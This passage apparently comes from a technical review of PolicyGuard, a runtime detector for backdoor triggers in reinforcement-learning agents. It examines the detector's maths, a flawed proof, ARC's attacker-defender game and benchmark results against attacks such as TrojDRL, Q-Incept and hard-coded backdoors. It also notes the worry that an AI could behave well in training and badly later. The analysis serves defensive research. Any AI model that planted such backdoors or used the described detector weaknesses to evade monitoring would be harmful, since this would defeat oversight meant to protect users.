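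Anyone who builds such a detector from the EDGE software should also check how the software computes the variance. The *EDGE* supplement describes an approximation called SoR, which leaves out the prior variance and the reduction and keeps only the part that depends on Σ. In the example, this would give 0.08 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.002 at a distance of 2. The unfamiliar step would have the lower score, so an alarm for high variance would miss it, although the approximation may be harmless for explaining rewards. Guo and Huang's formula includes all three terms.

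### Completing an unfinished episode

A monitor can compute the step part of the kernel immediately, but it must wait until the episode ends to compute the episode part. This is because the network computes the episode embedding e from h_T, the embedding of the last step. At step 30 of a 200-step episode, h_T does not exist yet.

Guo and Huang's solution is to borrow the missing steps from recorded episodes. At step t, the detector joins the steps observed so far to everything after step t in a recorded episode i:

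x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, x̃ₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾, …, x̃_T⁽ⁱ⁾

The symbols with a tilde come from the recording. Guo and Huang call the result a pseudo trajectory. The detector makes one for each of N recorded episodes, passes them all through the recurrent network, and computes the variance at step t in each.

The joins usually create transitions that could not happen in real play. In Breakout, the ball could be near the left wall at step 30 and near the right wall at step 31, with a different set of bricks remaining. The training data contained no such jumps, so they may increase the variance for both benign and triggered steps.

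To turn the N variances into one score, the detector takes their interquartile mean. It sorts them, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose eight pseudo trajectories give

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.90

The ordinary mean is 0.15, mostly because one ending fits badly. The interquartile mean, which uses only 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05, is 0.04.

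Guo and Huang cite *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2014) for this statistic. That paper addresses a different problem, estimating the means of clinical trials that published only summary figures such as quartiles. Its formula for a median and two quartiles, which *Simulation-based estimation of mean and standard deviation for meta-analysis* reproduces, averages those three numbers. In the example, this average is also about 0.04, so the choice between the two statistics probably makes little difference.

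### What can a borrowed ending change?

The recurrent network is causal, meaning that its output at step t depends only on steps up to t. Adding different endings after step t cannot alter hₜ. Comparing the parts of the variance formula across pseudo trajectories shows how little is left for the endings to affect:

| Part of the calculation | Depends on | Changes with the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| Step embedding hₜ | Observed steps 1 to t | No |
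| Step part of KₜZ | hₜ and the inducing points | No |
| Episode embedding e | The whole pseudo trajectory | Yes |
| Episode part of KₜZ | e and the inducing points | Yes |
| Prior variance Kₜₜ | The weights αₜ and αₑ | No |
| K_ZZ and Σ | Training | No |

Only the episode part can change. If the detector used only the step part, all N variances and their interquartile mean would be identical, so the pseudo trajectories would have no effect. However, Guo and Huang's proof for their detector uses only the step part, computing the variance from hₜ and omitting the episode embedding.

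In their experiments, however, which varied the number of pseudo trajectories from 16 to 256, detection was noticeably worse below 64. This could not happen if every pseudo trajectory gave the same variance, so the detector they tested presumably includes the episode part.

The formula in the main text clearly keeps the agent's observed history, but the caption of the overview diagram suggests another possible explanation. It describes substituting the suspicious observation and action into a recorded episode, which could mean that the detector replaces only one step and keeps the recorded history before it. Then hₜ would differ between pseudo trajectories and averaging over more of them would help, but the score would largely ignore what the agent had been doing.

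If the episode part is responsible, it is not obvious that it should help. Take the single inducing point again, with equal weights for the two parts, so that the kernel value is the average of a step value and an episode value. A benign step lies 0.5 from the inducing point and a triggered step lies 2 away. Suppose four borrowed endings put the episode embedding at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2:

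| Step | Episode distance 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Triggered | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The benign step with the worst-fitting ending has the same variance as the triggered step with the best-fitting one. Averaging over endings puts the two steps back in the right order, which is consistent with the finding that the detector needs a fair number of endings. But the gap between the two scores is 0.33, compared with 0.68 for the step part alone. In this example, the borrowed endings add noise that the averaging then has to remove.

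The example assumes that the trigger does not affect the episode embedding. In practice, traces of it could remain in the recurrent network's memory until the end of the pseudo trajectory, which would move the triggered episode further from the inducing points and widen the gap. How much remains probably depends on when the attack happens. If it happens at step 10, the 190 recorded steps of clean play that follow may dominate the embedding. Only 10 recorded steps follow an attack at step 190, so most of that pseudo trajectory is the agent's real behaviour. The same kind of attack could therefore score differently early and late in an episode.

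Whether the borrowed episode ended in a win or a loss may also matter. Episodes cluster by wins and losses in the EDGE experiments, so attaching a recorded win to a failing agent's history could make the combined episode look like a normal win.

A simple way to settle the question is to set αₑ to zero when computing the score and compare the two versions on the same attacks. Guo and Huang do not report this comparison. It would also be worth making because the pseudo trajectories add so much computation. With 64 of them, scoring step 10 requires 64 × 190 = 12,160 further updates of the recurrent network, whereas the step part needs only the one update that produces hₜ.

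### Details that are still unclear

Guo and Huang give the number of inducing points as 600 in the text but 100 in a table of settings for the Atari games. The most likely explanation is that the numbers are for different games, since the *EDGE* supplement lists 100 for Pong and 600 for its two humanoid games. But the 600 appears in a passage about training in general, so a reader rebuilding the Atari detector cannot be sure which number to use.

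The number of points could affect detection considerably. With too few points to cover normal play, many ordinary steps will lie far from all of them and have a high variance. For Kick-And-Defend, the supplement reports that reward prediction and explanations generally improved as the number rose from 200 to 1,000, and that 600 was enough for decent results. It did not measure trigger detection, and Guo and Huang's experiments do not vary the number.

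The EDGE settings are harder to carry over to PolicyGuard because PolicyGuard's step embeddings are much larger. EDGE used 4 numbers per embedding in Pong and 8 in the humanoid games, while PolicyGuard uses 256 and 128. If two embeddings differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, the distance between them is 0.2 with 4 coordinates but 1.6 with 256. In the example with one inducing point, those distances give variances of 0.14 and 0.93. Training can compensate by learning a longer length scale, but 100 inducing points that cover a 4-dimensional space well may cover a 256-dimensional one poorly.

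It is also unclear whose behaviour the model represents. Guo and Huang describe training it on the suspect agent's own normal play, but also state that the policies they evaluated were separate from those used to train the Gaussian process. If so, the model learned how comparable agents play, and some of its uncertainty could reflect harmless differences in style. Training on the suspect agent's own play would remove those differences, so a defender who did this might get better results than the published ones.

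Guo and Huang do not explain how to score an agent after step 200, the maximum length of a recorded episode. Without the patch, the TrojDRL agents in Breakout lasted far more than 200 steps on average. A monitor could restart its history every 200 steps or keep a moving window of recent steps. Restarting during an attack would erase the attack's earlier context. A moving window would often begin in the middle of play, and such sequences may be unlike the model's training episodes, which were recorded from the start.

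## What can be proved about detecting triggered steps?

PolicyGuard can work only if triggered steps tend to have a higher variance than benign ones. Guo and Huang support this with a bound, which implies that the variance at a benign step falls as the defender records more normal play, and a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than benign steps. The bound holds for a standard Gaussian process but does not directly apply to their detector, and the proof of the theorem contains an error.

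### A bound for familiar steps

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, proved the bound for a Gaussian process that learns a function from noisy measurements of its values. To bound the variance at a point x, they count only the n training points within a distance ρ of it. If the variance before training is 1, the result is

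Var(x) ≤ [ n(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + σ² ] / [ n(1 + 2Lρ) + σ² ]

Here σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and L is the kernel's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the kernel can change with distance. The radius ρ must not exceed 1/L. For a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, L is about 0.61. With σ² = 0.1, the bound takes these values:

| Training points within ρ | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.005 |
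|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.013 |

At a fixed radius ρ, extra neighbours soon stop lowering the bound, because it treats every neighbour as if it were ρ away. The bound reaches zero only if the radius shrinks towards zero while the number of points inside it grows without limit. Guo and Huang state this condition in a corollary and conclude that a defender can reduce the variance at any benign step to zero by collecting enough trajectories.

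The amount of data needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions, d. For N randomly drawn training points, Lederer and colleagues show that the condition holds if the points can fall anywhere near x and the radius shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/d). With four million steps and the 256-dimensional embeddings of the Atari detector, N^(−1/d) is 0.94, so the data would shrink the radius by only about 6 per cent, compared with 95 per cent in five dimensions. They also note that the data need not fill the whole space, provided they are dense on a lower-dimensional surface that contains x. Embeddings of normal play may well lie close to such a surface, but Guo and Huang do not estimate its dimension.

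The corollary is also hard to apply to PolicyGuard because Lederer and colleagues assume a measurement at every training point, whereas PolicyGuard learns from one final reward per episode. If 200 independent values each have a variance of 1, knowing only their sum reduces the variance of each value to just 0.995. The model can reduce the variance further only by comparing many episodes that share similar steps.

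The other obstacle is the fixed number of inducing points. In the earlier example with one inducing point, a step half a unit from that point keeps a variance of at least 0.22 no matter how many episodes the defender records, because more data can reduce only the uncertainty at the inducing point. Training can move the inducing points, but a few hundred of them cannot be arbitrarily close to every benign step.

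Even where the bound applies, it is only an upper limit on variance, and its formula is the same for benign and triggered steps. If a triggered step has many normal steps close to it, the formula guarantees low variance, so the detector will miss it. If it has none, the bound is 1, and the variance could be anything from 0 to 1. To prove that detection works, Guo and Huang also need a lower limit for triggered steps.

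### What the detection theorem assumes

Their detection theorem is meant to fill this gap. It states that

E[U(triggered step)] > E[U(benign step)]

under three assumptions. The defender trains the model in a clean environment, the inducing points represent clean behaviour, and the embedding of a triggered step is farther from its nearest inducing point than the embedding of a benign step is, by some margin δ greater than zero:

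min ‖h_trg − zᵢ‖ > min ‖h − zᵢ‖ + δ

The variance largely measures distance from the inducing points, so the third assumption contains much of the conclusion. Whether a backdoor moves the embedding that far is an empirical question. Guo and Huang's evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings, where triggered steps are easy to separate from benign steps and inducing points. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can distort larger distances, so the plot cannot confirm the inequality. Measuring the distances in the original space would be a more direct test.

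The assumption is most doubtful for in-distribution triggers. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) notes that these triggers rely on conditions that are rare but otherwise normal. An unusual action in response to the trigger could still move the embedding away from normal play, but this is not guaranteed.

If the rest of the proof is right, the assumption cannot hold for every pair of steps. The proof is meant to show that the triggered step scores higher than the untriggered one in any pair that satisfies the assumption, so the AUROC would be 1 if every pair satisfied it. Guo and Huang measured an AUROC of 0.843 against Q-Incept in Pong, which means about 16 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order.

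A higher expected score for triggered steps would also be a weak guarantee by itself. Suppose every benign step scores 0.35, while triggered steps score 0.30 nine times out of ten and 1.00 otherwise. The triggered steps have the higher mean, 0.37, but the AUROC is only 0.10.

### An error in the proof

In their proof, Guo and Huang argue that a triggered step is farther from the inducing points, so its kernel values are smaller, the reduction in variance is smaller, and the remaining variance is larger. Their assumption covers only the nearest inducing point, but they apply it to all of them. More seriously, they infer from the positive definiteness of K_ZZ⁻¹ that smaller kernel values make the reduction KₜZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_Zₜ smaller. Positive definiteness only ensures that the reduction is positive whenever the kernel values are not all zero. The reduction can still rise when every kernel value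 falls, because K_ZZ⁻¹ usually has some negative entries, which correct for overlap between inducing points.

The following counterexample does not come from the published literature, but a reader can check it with a calculator. Take a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 and place two inducing points at (−0.2295, 0) and (0.2295, 0). The kernel value between them is c = 0.90. For a step with kernel values k₁ and k₂, the reduction is

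(k₁² + k₂² − 2ck₁k₂) / (1 − c²)

We assume for now that the function's values at the inducing points are known exactly, so the variational term (the part of the formula that depends on Σ) is zero.

| Step | Position | Distances | Kernel values | Reduction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0, 0.922) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.637 and 0.637 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Triggered | (1.2295, 0) | 1.459 and 1.000 | 0.345 and 0.607 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

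The triggered step is farther from both inducing points and has smaller kernel values, yet its variance is lower. An alarm for high variance would therefore rank the two steps in the wrong order. The example satisfies the theorem's distance assumption with a margin of, say, 0.04, and the stronger version that the proof uses.

This is because two inducing points close together give the model a rough estimate of the function's height between them and its slope along the line joining them. The slope helps to predict the function's value at the triggered step, which lies on that line. It doesn't help at the benign step, which lies off to one side, so the two points provide almost the same information there.

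The result also depends on the variational term, which the proof does not compare between the two steps. If the model has independent errors at the two inducing points, each with a variance above about 0.05, the triggered step scores higher, because two noisy values so close together give a poor estimate of the slope. But if the remaining uncertainty is K_ZZ multiplied by some number below 1, the triggered step still scores lower.

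The error matters less for steps that are very far from all the inducing points. Their kernel values are all close to zero, so the model has almost nothing to subtract from the prior variance or add back to it, and the score stays near its maximum. If a step is at least r length scales from each of M inducing points, then, with a prior variance of 1,

U ≥ 1 − M e^(−r²) / λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K_ZZ, which is small when some inducing points are nearly redundant. In the counterexample, λ is 0.1. At r = 3 the formula guarantees a variance above 0.99, but at r = 1, about where the triggered step lies, it guarantees nothing. With 600 inducing points and λ = 0.001, a step would have to be about 4.2 length scales away for a guaranteed variance of 0.99.

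A valid version of the theorem could therefore assume that triggered steps are several length scales from every inducing point, not just farther away than benign steps. This assumption is much stronger, and an attacker would have good reason to violate it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask more generally when any detector could recognise a triggered input at runtime. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that their interest came partly from the worry that an AI system might behave well in training and badly later, which resembles a backdoor that no attacker planted. They chose runtime detection because an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal, as *Planting Undetectable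 Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their game concerns a class of functions F, such as all neural networks of a certain size, that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
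4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input from D or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D, but has no separate copy of f for comparison.

The defender can win the game only because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose x*, they could take any two functions that differ only at x* and call either one the original, leaving the defender no basis for deciding which output was corrupted. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, f could contain an oddity at x* that f* removes, which would make the tampered function look more normal than the original.

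### When the defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class F is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

except that it never falls below one half, which guessing achieves. With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the defender can win at least 98.5 per cent of the time, but the worst-case attacker can keep this below 99.96 per cent.

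Neural networks are far more flexible. ARC notes that their VC dimension is similar to their number of parameters. For a network with a VC dimension d of one million, the formula guarantees the defender a 99 per cent success rate only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one in 1.5 billion inputs. If the backdoor may change one in a million, the worst-case attacker can leave any defender doing little better than guessing. Trained networks often learn from less data than such worst-case formulas imply, so a practical defender might do better.

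The winning method is to relearn the function and see whether the new version agrees:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
2. Learn a new function from these examples and use it to predict the answer at the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times.
4. Raise the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

Since f* differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, each set of examples has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where they differ. Most of the new functions are therefore learned only from f's outputs, and their vote recovers f's output.

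Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that samples one function from those close to the suspect function and raises an alarm if the two disagree at the input. They suggest random changes to a network's parameters as a practical approximation. Jin and colleagues' test also disturbs the network, but its warning sign is an unusually stable prediction. The warning signs are opposite because Jin and colleagues' triggers work on almost any image, whereas the trigger in the game is a rare exception within the normal inputs, and a similar function will usually lack that exception.

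### When computing time is limited

The best known learner for this voting method takes exponential time, which is too slow for an agent that must act within milliseconds. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm can learn the class F from examples in polynomial time, the voting method can also run in polynomial time. But a class that can be defended in polynomial time cannot always be learned in polynomial time.

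Decision trees show how defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that requires 17 bits to have particular values receives one input in 131,072. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to send its trigger to such a deep leaf, so the defender can raise the alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf that is too deep. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a tolerated error of 1 per cent, the alarm starts at a depth of 17, and the proof requires ε to be below one in ten billion. The check takes one evaluation of the tree and no training data, but it requires access to the tree's structure, which a black-box defender lacks.

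Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The attacker can change the circuit's output on a single input and scramble the circuit so that an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even with access to the whole circuit. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but the result rules out a runtime detector that is both efficient and guaranteed to work on every model.

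An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies cases where the model can learn the rule for which inputs count as triggers only from the labels of training examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with the same training procedure and as many labelled examples can relearn it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a clean environment does not provide, and the result does not cover an attacker who edits the agent directly.

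### How an agent differs from the game

A policy also turns an input into an answer, so the game can describe a single step of an agent's play. The trigger and the harmless input are both drawn at random from D, so the trigger is no more unusual than any other observation. A novelty detector that used only the observation would therefore win exactly half the time. To do better, a detector has to use the action or how the policy computes it.

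A TrojDRL patch, by contrast, never appears in clean play, so it lies outside D and the voting method's guarantee does not cover it, although the patch may be easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Guo and Huang's distance assumption suits this kind of trigger better. Neither guarantee covers a trigger that an attacker deliberately picks from within the normal distribution, because such a trigger is neither random nor necessarily far from normal play.

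In the game, each input is drawn independently, but an agent's earlier actions affect what it observes. After a few triggered actions, a relearned policy may therefore have few relevant examples and could choose different actions from the agent for harmless reasons. If an opponent's earlier moves activate the backdoor, the input also has to include the recent history, which makes the space of possible inputs much larger. Many policies also choose at random between good actions, so a single difference from a relearned policy is weak evidence of a trigger. But an attack on an agent usually has to last for several steps, which gives the defender more than one chance to notice it.

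*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that control mobile networks, uses a formal model that includes some of this structure. At step t, the agent observes

sₜ† = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the true state and f is now the attacker's trigger function, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the environment then changes according to the true state and the action. The attacker can choose the trigger, but it must lie in a subspace at right angles to another one, which in effect represents normal observations. This assumption plays much the same role as Guo and Huang's distance from the inducing points, and it excludes triggers made of normal elements. The model also leaves out attacks like that of Wang and colleagues, which do not alter the victim's observations.

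## How well has the Gaussian process detector worked in tests?

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on simulated games and measured an average AUROC of 0.856 against triggers in the agent's observation and 0.859 against triggers in an opponent's movements. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published replication or critique, so all the direct evidence comes from one paper.

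### Seven games, and four triggered steps per attack

For the observation triggers, Guo and Huang used TrojDRL to plant backdoors in agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The trigger was a three-by-three patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen, and the agent responded to it with a randomly chosen action. For the opponent triggers, they used Wang and colleagues' attack in four two-player contests in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a race between ants, a race between humanoids, the blocking game You-Shall-Not-Pass, and sumo. The trigger was a sequence of random movements by the opponent.

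The tests used a model of normal behaviour fitted to 20,000 clean episodes, a number that a separate test suggested was a good balance between accuracy and resource use. *ORAN-DEFEND*, the defence for mobile-network agents, uses 2,048 clean states by default and achieved full recovery with only eight, though its assumption about where triggers lie makes the task easier.

The test set contained 10,000 steps, drawn evenly from benign and backdoored agents. Only the first four steps after a backdoor's activation counted as triggered, so that every triggered step came before the agent would normally fail. This probably made the test harder, because the agent had little time to reach unusual positions.

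At each step, an attack had a 20 per cent chance of starting, and it then continued until the game ended. In the Atari games, an attack would therefore start at step 5 on average, and within the first 20 steps in 99 per cent of episodes. Guo and Huang do not say whether the benign steps came from equally early in the episodes. If they did not, any drift in the score during an episode could have raised or lowered the AUROC.

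The benign steps also seem to come from clean agents, not from backdoored agents before the trigger appeared. If so, part of the difference in scores could come from how the two kinds of agent play rather than from the trigger. Scoring the backdoored agents' own untriggered steps would have ruled this out.

### Where other defences did better

Guo and Huang compared PolicyGuard with five other defences. STRIP blends the current observation with clean images and looks for predictions that stay too certain. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all pixel values by factors such as 3, 5 and 7 and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, then looks for steps that activate the network in a similar way. PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to find movements that make the agent fail. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts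 from episodes the agent lost. It finds the steps that best explain the loss, identifies which observation features drove the agent's actions at those steps, and retrains the agent to ignore them.

The table gives each method's AUROC against learned backdoors, meaning those that training built into the agent's network. A dash means the method does not apply to that game.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Ant race | Humanoid race | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Sumo |
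|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| SHINE | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| STRIP | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.917 | – | – | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.847 | – | – | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.704 | – | – | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | – | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.786 | 0.708 |

PolicyGuard has the best score in only three of the seven games. STRIP leads in all three Atari games, with an average score of 0.900, and SHINE leads in the ant race, which is PolicyGuard's weakest game. SCALE-UP also scores slightly higher than PolicyGuard in Space Invaders. The abstract describes PolicyGuard as the state of the art "in most cases", which is true only if the count includes seven further tests with a different kind of backdoor.

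Guo and Huang give no error bars, and some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. If each game had its own 10,000 independent test steps, half of them triggered, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 would be about 0.004. But one attack can contribute up to four triggered steps. If those four were perfectly correlated, the standard error would rise to about 0.007, and differences between individual trained agents would add to it. SCALE-UP's lead of 0.005 in Space Invaders and SHINE's lead of 0.015 in the ant race could easily be due to chance.

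STRIP's advantage is larger and more consistent, but STRIP requires the agent's action probabilities, which PolicyGuard does not need. Both STRIP and SCALE-UP must also be able to query the agent with altered screens, while PolicyGuard only observes the agent as it runs.

The advantage may also depend on the trigger. Guo and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 photographs, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.989 against BadNets patches but only 0.475 against WaNet's warping. All the observation triggers in the PolicyGuard tests were patches. On this evidence, STRIP is the better choice for a defender who can query the agent and see its action probabilities, and who mainly fears a learned response to a patch.

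### Were the other defences at their best?

SHINE and PolicyCleanse are harder to compare with PolicyGuard because neither produces an alarm for each step in its original form. Yuan and colleagues designed SHINE, which they call a "postmortem" defence, for an environment that may already contain the trigger. It needs only a few episodes that the agent lost because of the trigger. In Pong, 20 lost episodes and 180 won ones were enough to recover the trigger almost perfectly.

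Guo and Huang ran every baseline in a clean environment, where none could learn from examples of the attack. This matches the conditions for PolicyGuard, but SHINE was meant to work with such examples. In a clean environment, an agent loses for ordinary reasons, so explaining its losses does not reveal a trigger.

SHINE's first stage is EDGE, the same model that PolicyGuard adapts. Yuan and colleagues rank steps by the weight EDGE gives them when it predicts the reward. Guo and Huang say they instead used the function's values at the inducing points (u), and that this gave SHINE its best performance. The comparison is therefore largely between two ways of using the same kind of model, and SHINE had the advantage of seeing the complete episode.

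The scores for STRIP and Neural Cleanse are easier to trust, because Yuan and colleagues had already tested both in the same Atari games. They measured something different, how accurately each method identified the trigger, and reported it as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. STRIP scored 0.853 in Pong, 0.909 in Breakout and 0.934 in Space Invaders, while Neural Cleanse never exceeded 0.30. Each figure is the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.036. Both papers found that STRIP was much stronger than Neural Cleanse and that it did worst in Pong and best in Space Invaders.

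PolicyCleanse normally pools many searches to judge a whole agent, and Guo and Huang do not explain how they turned this verdict into a score for each step. Its success also depends on how long it searches. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) reports a detection rate of 60.9 per cent for PolicyCleanse in a humanoid game after 1,000 episodes of search, compared with 80 per cent after 3,000 episodes in the original work. Guo and Huang do not state how many episodes of search they used. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain PolicyCleanse's low scores, because Junfeng Guo is the first author of PolicyCleanse and SCALE-UP as well as PolicyGuard.

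### When the backdoor is outside the network

The other seven tests used hard-coded backdoors, in which an if-statement switches from the agent's normal policy to a separate failing one when it recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore does not have to train one network to do two things. The table compares average AUROCs for the two kinds of backdoor:

| Method | Atari, learned | Atari, hard-coded | Two-player, learned | Two-player, hard-coded |
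|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |

For the hard-coded tests, Guo and Huang replaced Neural Cleanse with B3D, a black-box version of it.

PolicyGuard models what the agent does, so it works the same way whether a neural network or an if-statement produced the action. Its score rose most in the ant race, from 0.766 to 0.827, above SHINE's 0.803.

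These results also reduce the concern that differences in playing style inflated the results for learned backdoors. An agent with a hard-coded backdoor normally plays exactly as the clean policy does, so benign steps from a clean agent are the right comparison. If style had inflated the earlier results, PolicyGuard should have done worse on hard-coded backdoors, but it did slightly better.

The near-total failure of the other methods is more puzzling. Guo and Huang explain that a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the learned parameters, so a method that searches for a trigger by optimisation cannot recover it. This explanation fits B3D's AUROC of exactly 0.500 in all three games. A detector gets that AUROC when it gives every step the same score, for example because its search found nothing.

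But neither STRIP nor SCALE-UP searches for a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as using only the model's inputs and output probabilities. Suppose the defender runs blended screens through the whole agent, including the if-statement, and the faded patch still activates that statement. The agent would then take the failing policy's action on one blend after another. STRIP is designed to detect this stability, so the AUROC should be high, not 0.48.

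The failure has at least two possible explanations. The researchers may have sent the altered screens only to the agent's normal network, which has never learned to respond to the patch. STRIP would then have had nothing to find, and the result would be an artefact of the test. Or the if-statement may require an exact match. Blending fades the patch and SCALE-UP's multiplication changes its pixel values, so the altered copies would not set off the backdoor. This would be a real weakness in both methods, because attackers can write the statement however they like.

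SCALE-UP's results slightly favour the first explanation. An if-statement that required an exact match would produce the attacker's action for the original screen and normal actions for the altered copies. Triggered steps would then look less consistent than benign ones, and the AUROC should fall well below 0.5, but it was between 0.462 and 0.495. Running altered screens through the complete agent, with both strict and tolerant if-statements, would show which explanation is correct.

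The official explanation is also incomplete for PolicyCleanse. Guo and colleagues designed it to use only the reward that the agent collects, not the agent's parameters. A hard-coded backdoor lowers this reward as much as a learned one does. The difference may be that a learned backdoor reacts partially to movements that resemble the trigger, so the search can build on those partial successes. A strict if-statement would not react until the opponent performed the whole sequence correctly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

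### Changing the trigger, the noise and the settings

Guo and Huang found that detection was about equally good for patches from three-by-three to six-by-six pixels. They trained three backdoored agents for each game and patch size. Even the largest patch covers only about 0.5 per cent of the 84-by-84 screen. The result is also consistent with the detector reacting mainly to the agent's action and its consequences.

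They also varied the length of the opponent's trigger from 5 to 20 steps and report that the AUROC stayed above 0.85 in the ant race and You-Shall-Not-Pass. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the AUROC for the ant race is 0.766.

The test of pseudo trajectories, the observed histories that the detector completes with borrowed endings, raises the same problem. In this test, detection was consistently best in Pong, followed by Breakout, the ant race and You-Shall-Not-Pass. In the main results, however, You-Shall-Not-Pass has the highest AUROC of the four and the ant race has by far the lowest. Guo and Huang do not comment on either difference. Different agents or settings could explain them, but that would mean the AUROC for a single game can change by more than 0.08 between experiments, which is larger than most of the gaps between PolicyGuard and SHINE.

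Random noise in the observations had little effect up to a magnitude of 0.2. Above that, detection became significantly worse, though less so in Pong and Breakout than in the two-player games. Guo and Huang suggest that this is because convolutional networks, which process the Atari screens, tolerate noise better than the simpler networks in the two-player detectors. Detection probably gets worse because noise makes benign steps unfamiliar too, so benign and triggered steps both score close to the maximum. The paper does not give a unit for the magnitude, so it is difficult to relate 0.2 to the error of a real sensor.

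In the latency test, PolicyGuard was slightly slower than STRIP and SCALE-UP and about 9 per cent faster than SHINE. Its actual advantage over SHINE is greater, because SHINE cannot start until the episode ends.

### A newer attack, with false-alarm rates

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues' attack, in two games, training each agent for about 40 million steps and using a four-by-four patch as the trigger:

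| | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Recall | 0.753 | 0.796 |
| False-positive rate | 0.101 | 0.097 |

The AUROCs are only slightly lower than those for TrojDRL, 0.857 and 0.869. This is expected because the detector uses only the trained agent, not information about how the attacker trained it.

This is the only test for which the paper gives recall and false-positive rates. A false-positive rate of 0.10 means flagging one benign step in ten, or about 20 in a clean episode of 200 steps. However, in a summary for general readers on the conference website, Guo and Huang say that PolicyGuard works "while rarely raising false alarms".

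A reader can also work out how hard it would be to catch the triggered steps that the detector missed. Imagine an alarm with the recall and false-positive rate reported for Pong, but with no information beyond "flagged" and "not flagged". Its AUROC would be

(1 + 0.753 − 0.101) / 2 = 0.826

The actual AUROC, 0.843, is only 0.017 higher, so the score does little to separate triggered from benign steps below the threshold. If each further gain in recall brings more false alarms than the last, as is usually assumed, catching 90 per cent of the triggered steps in Pong would mean flagging at least about half of the benign ones. In Breakout, it would mean flagging at least about 40 per cent.

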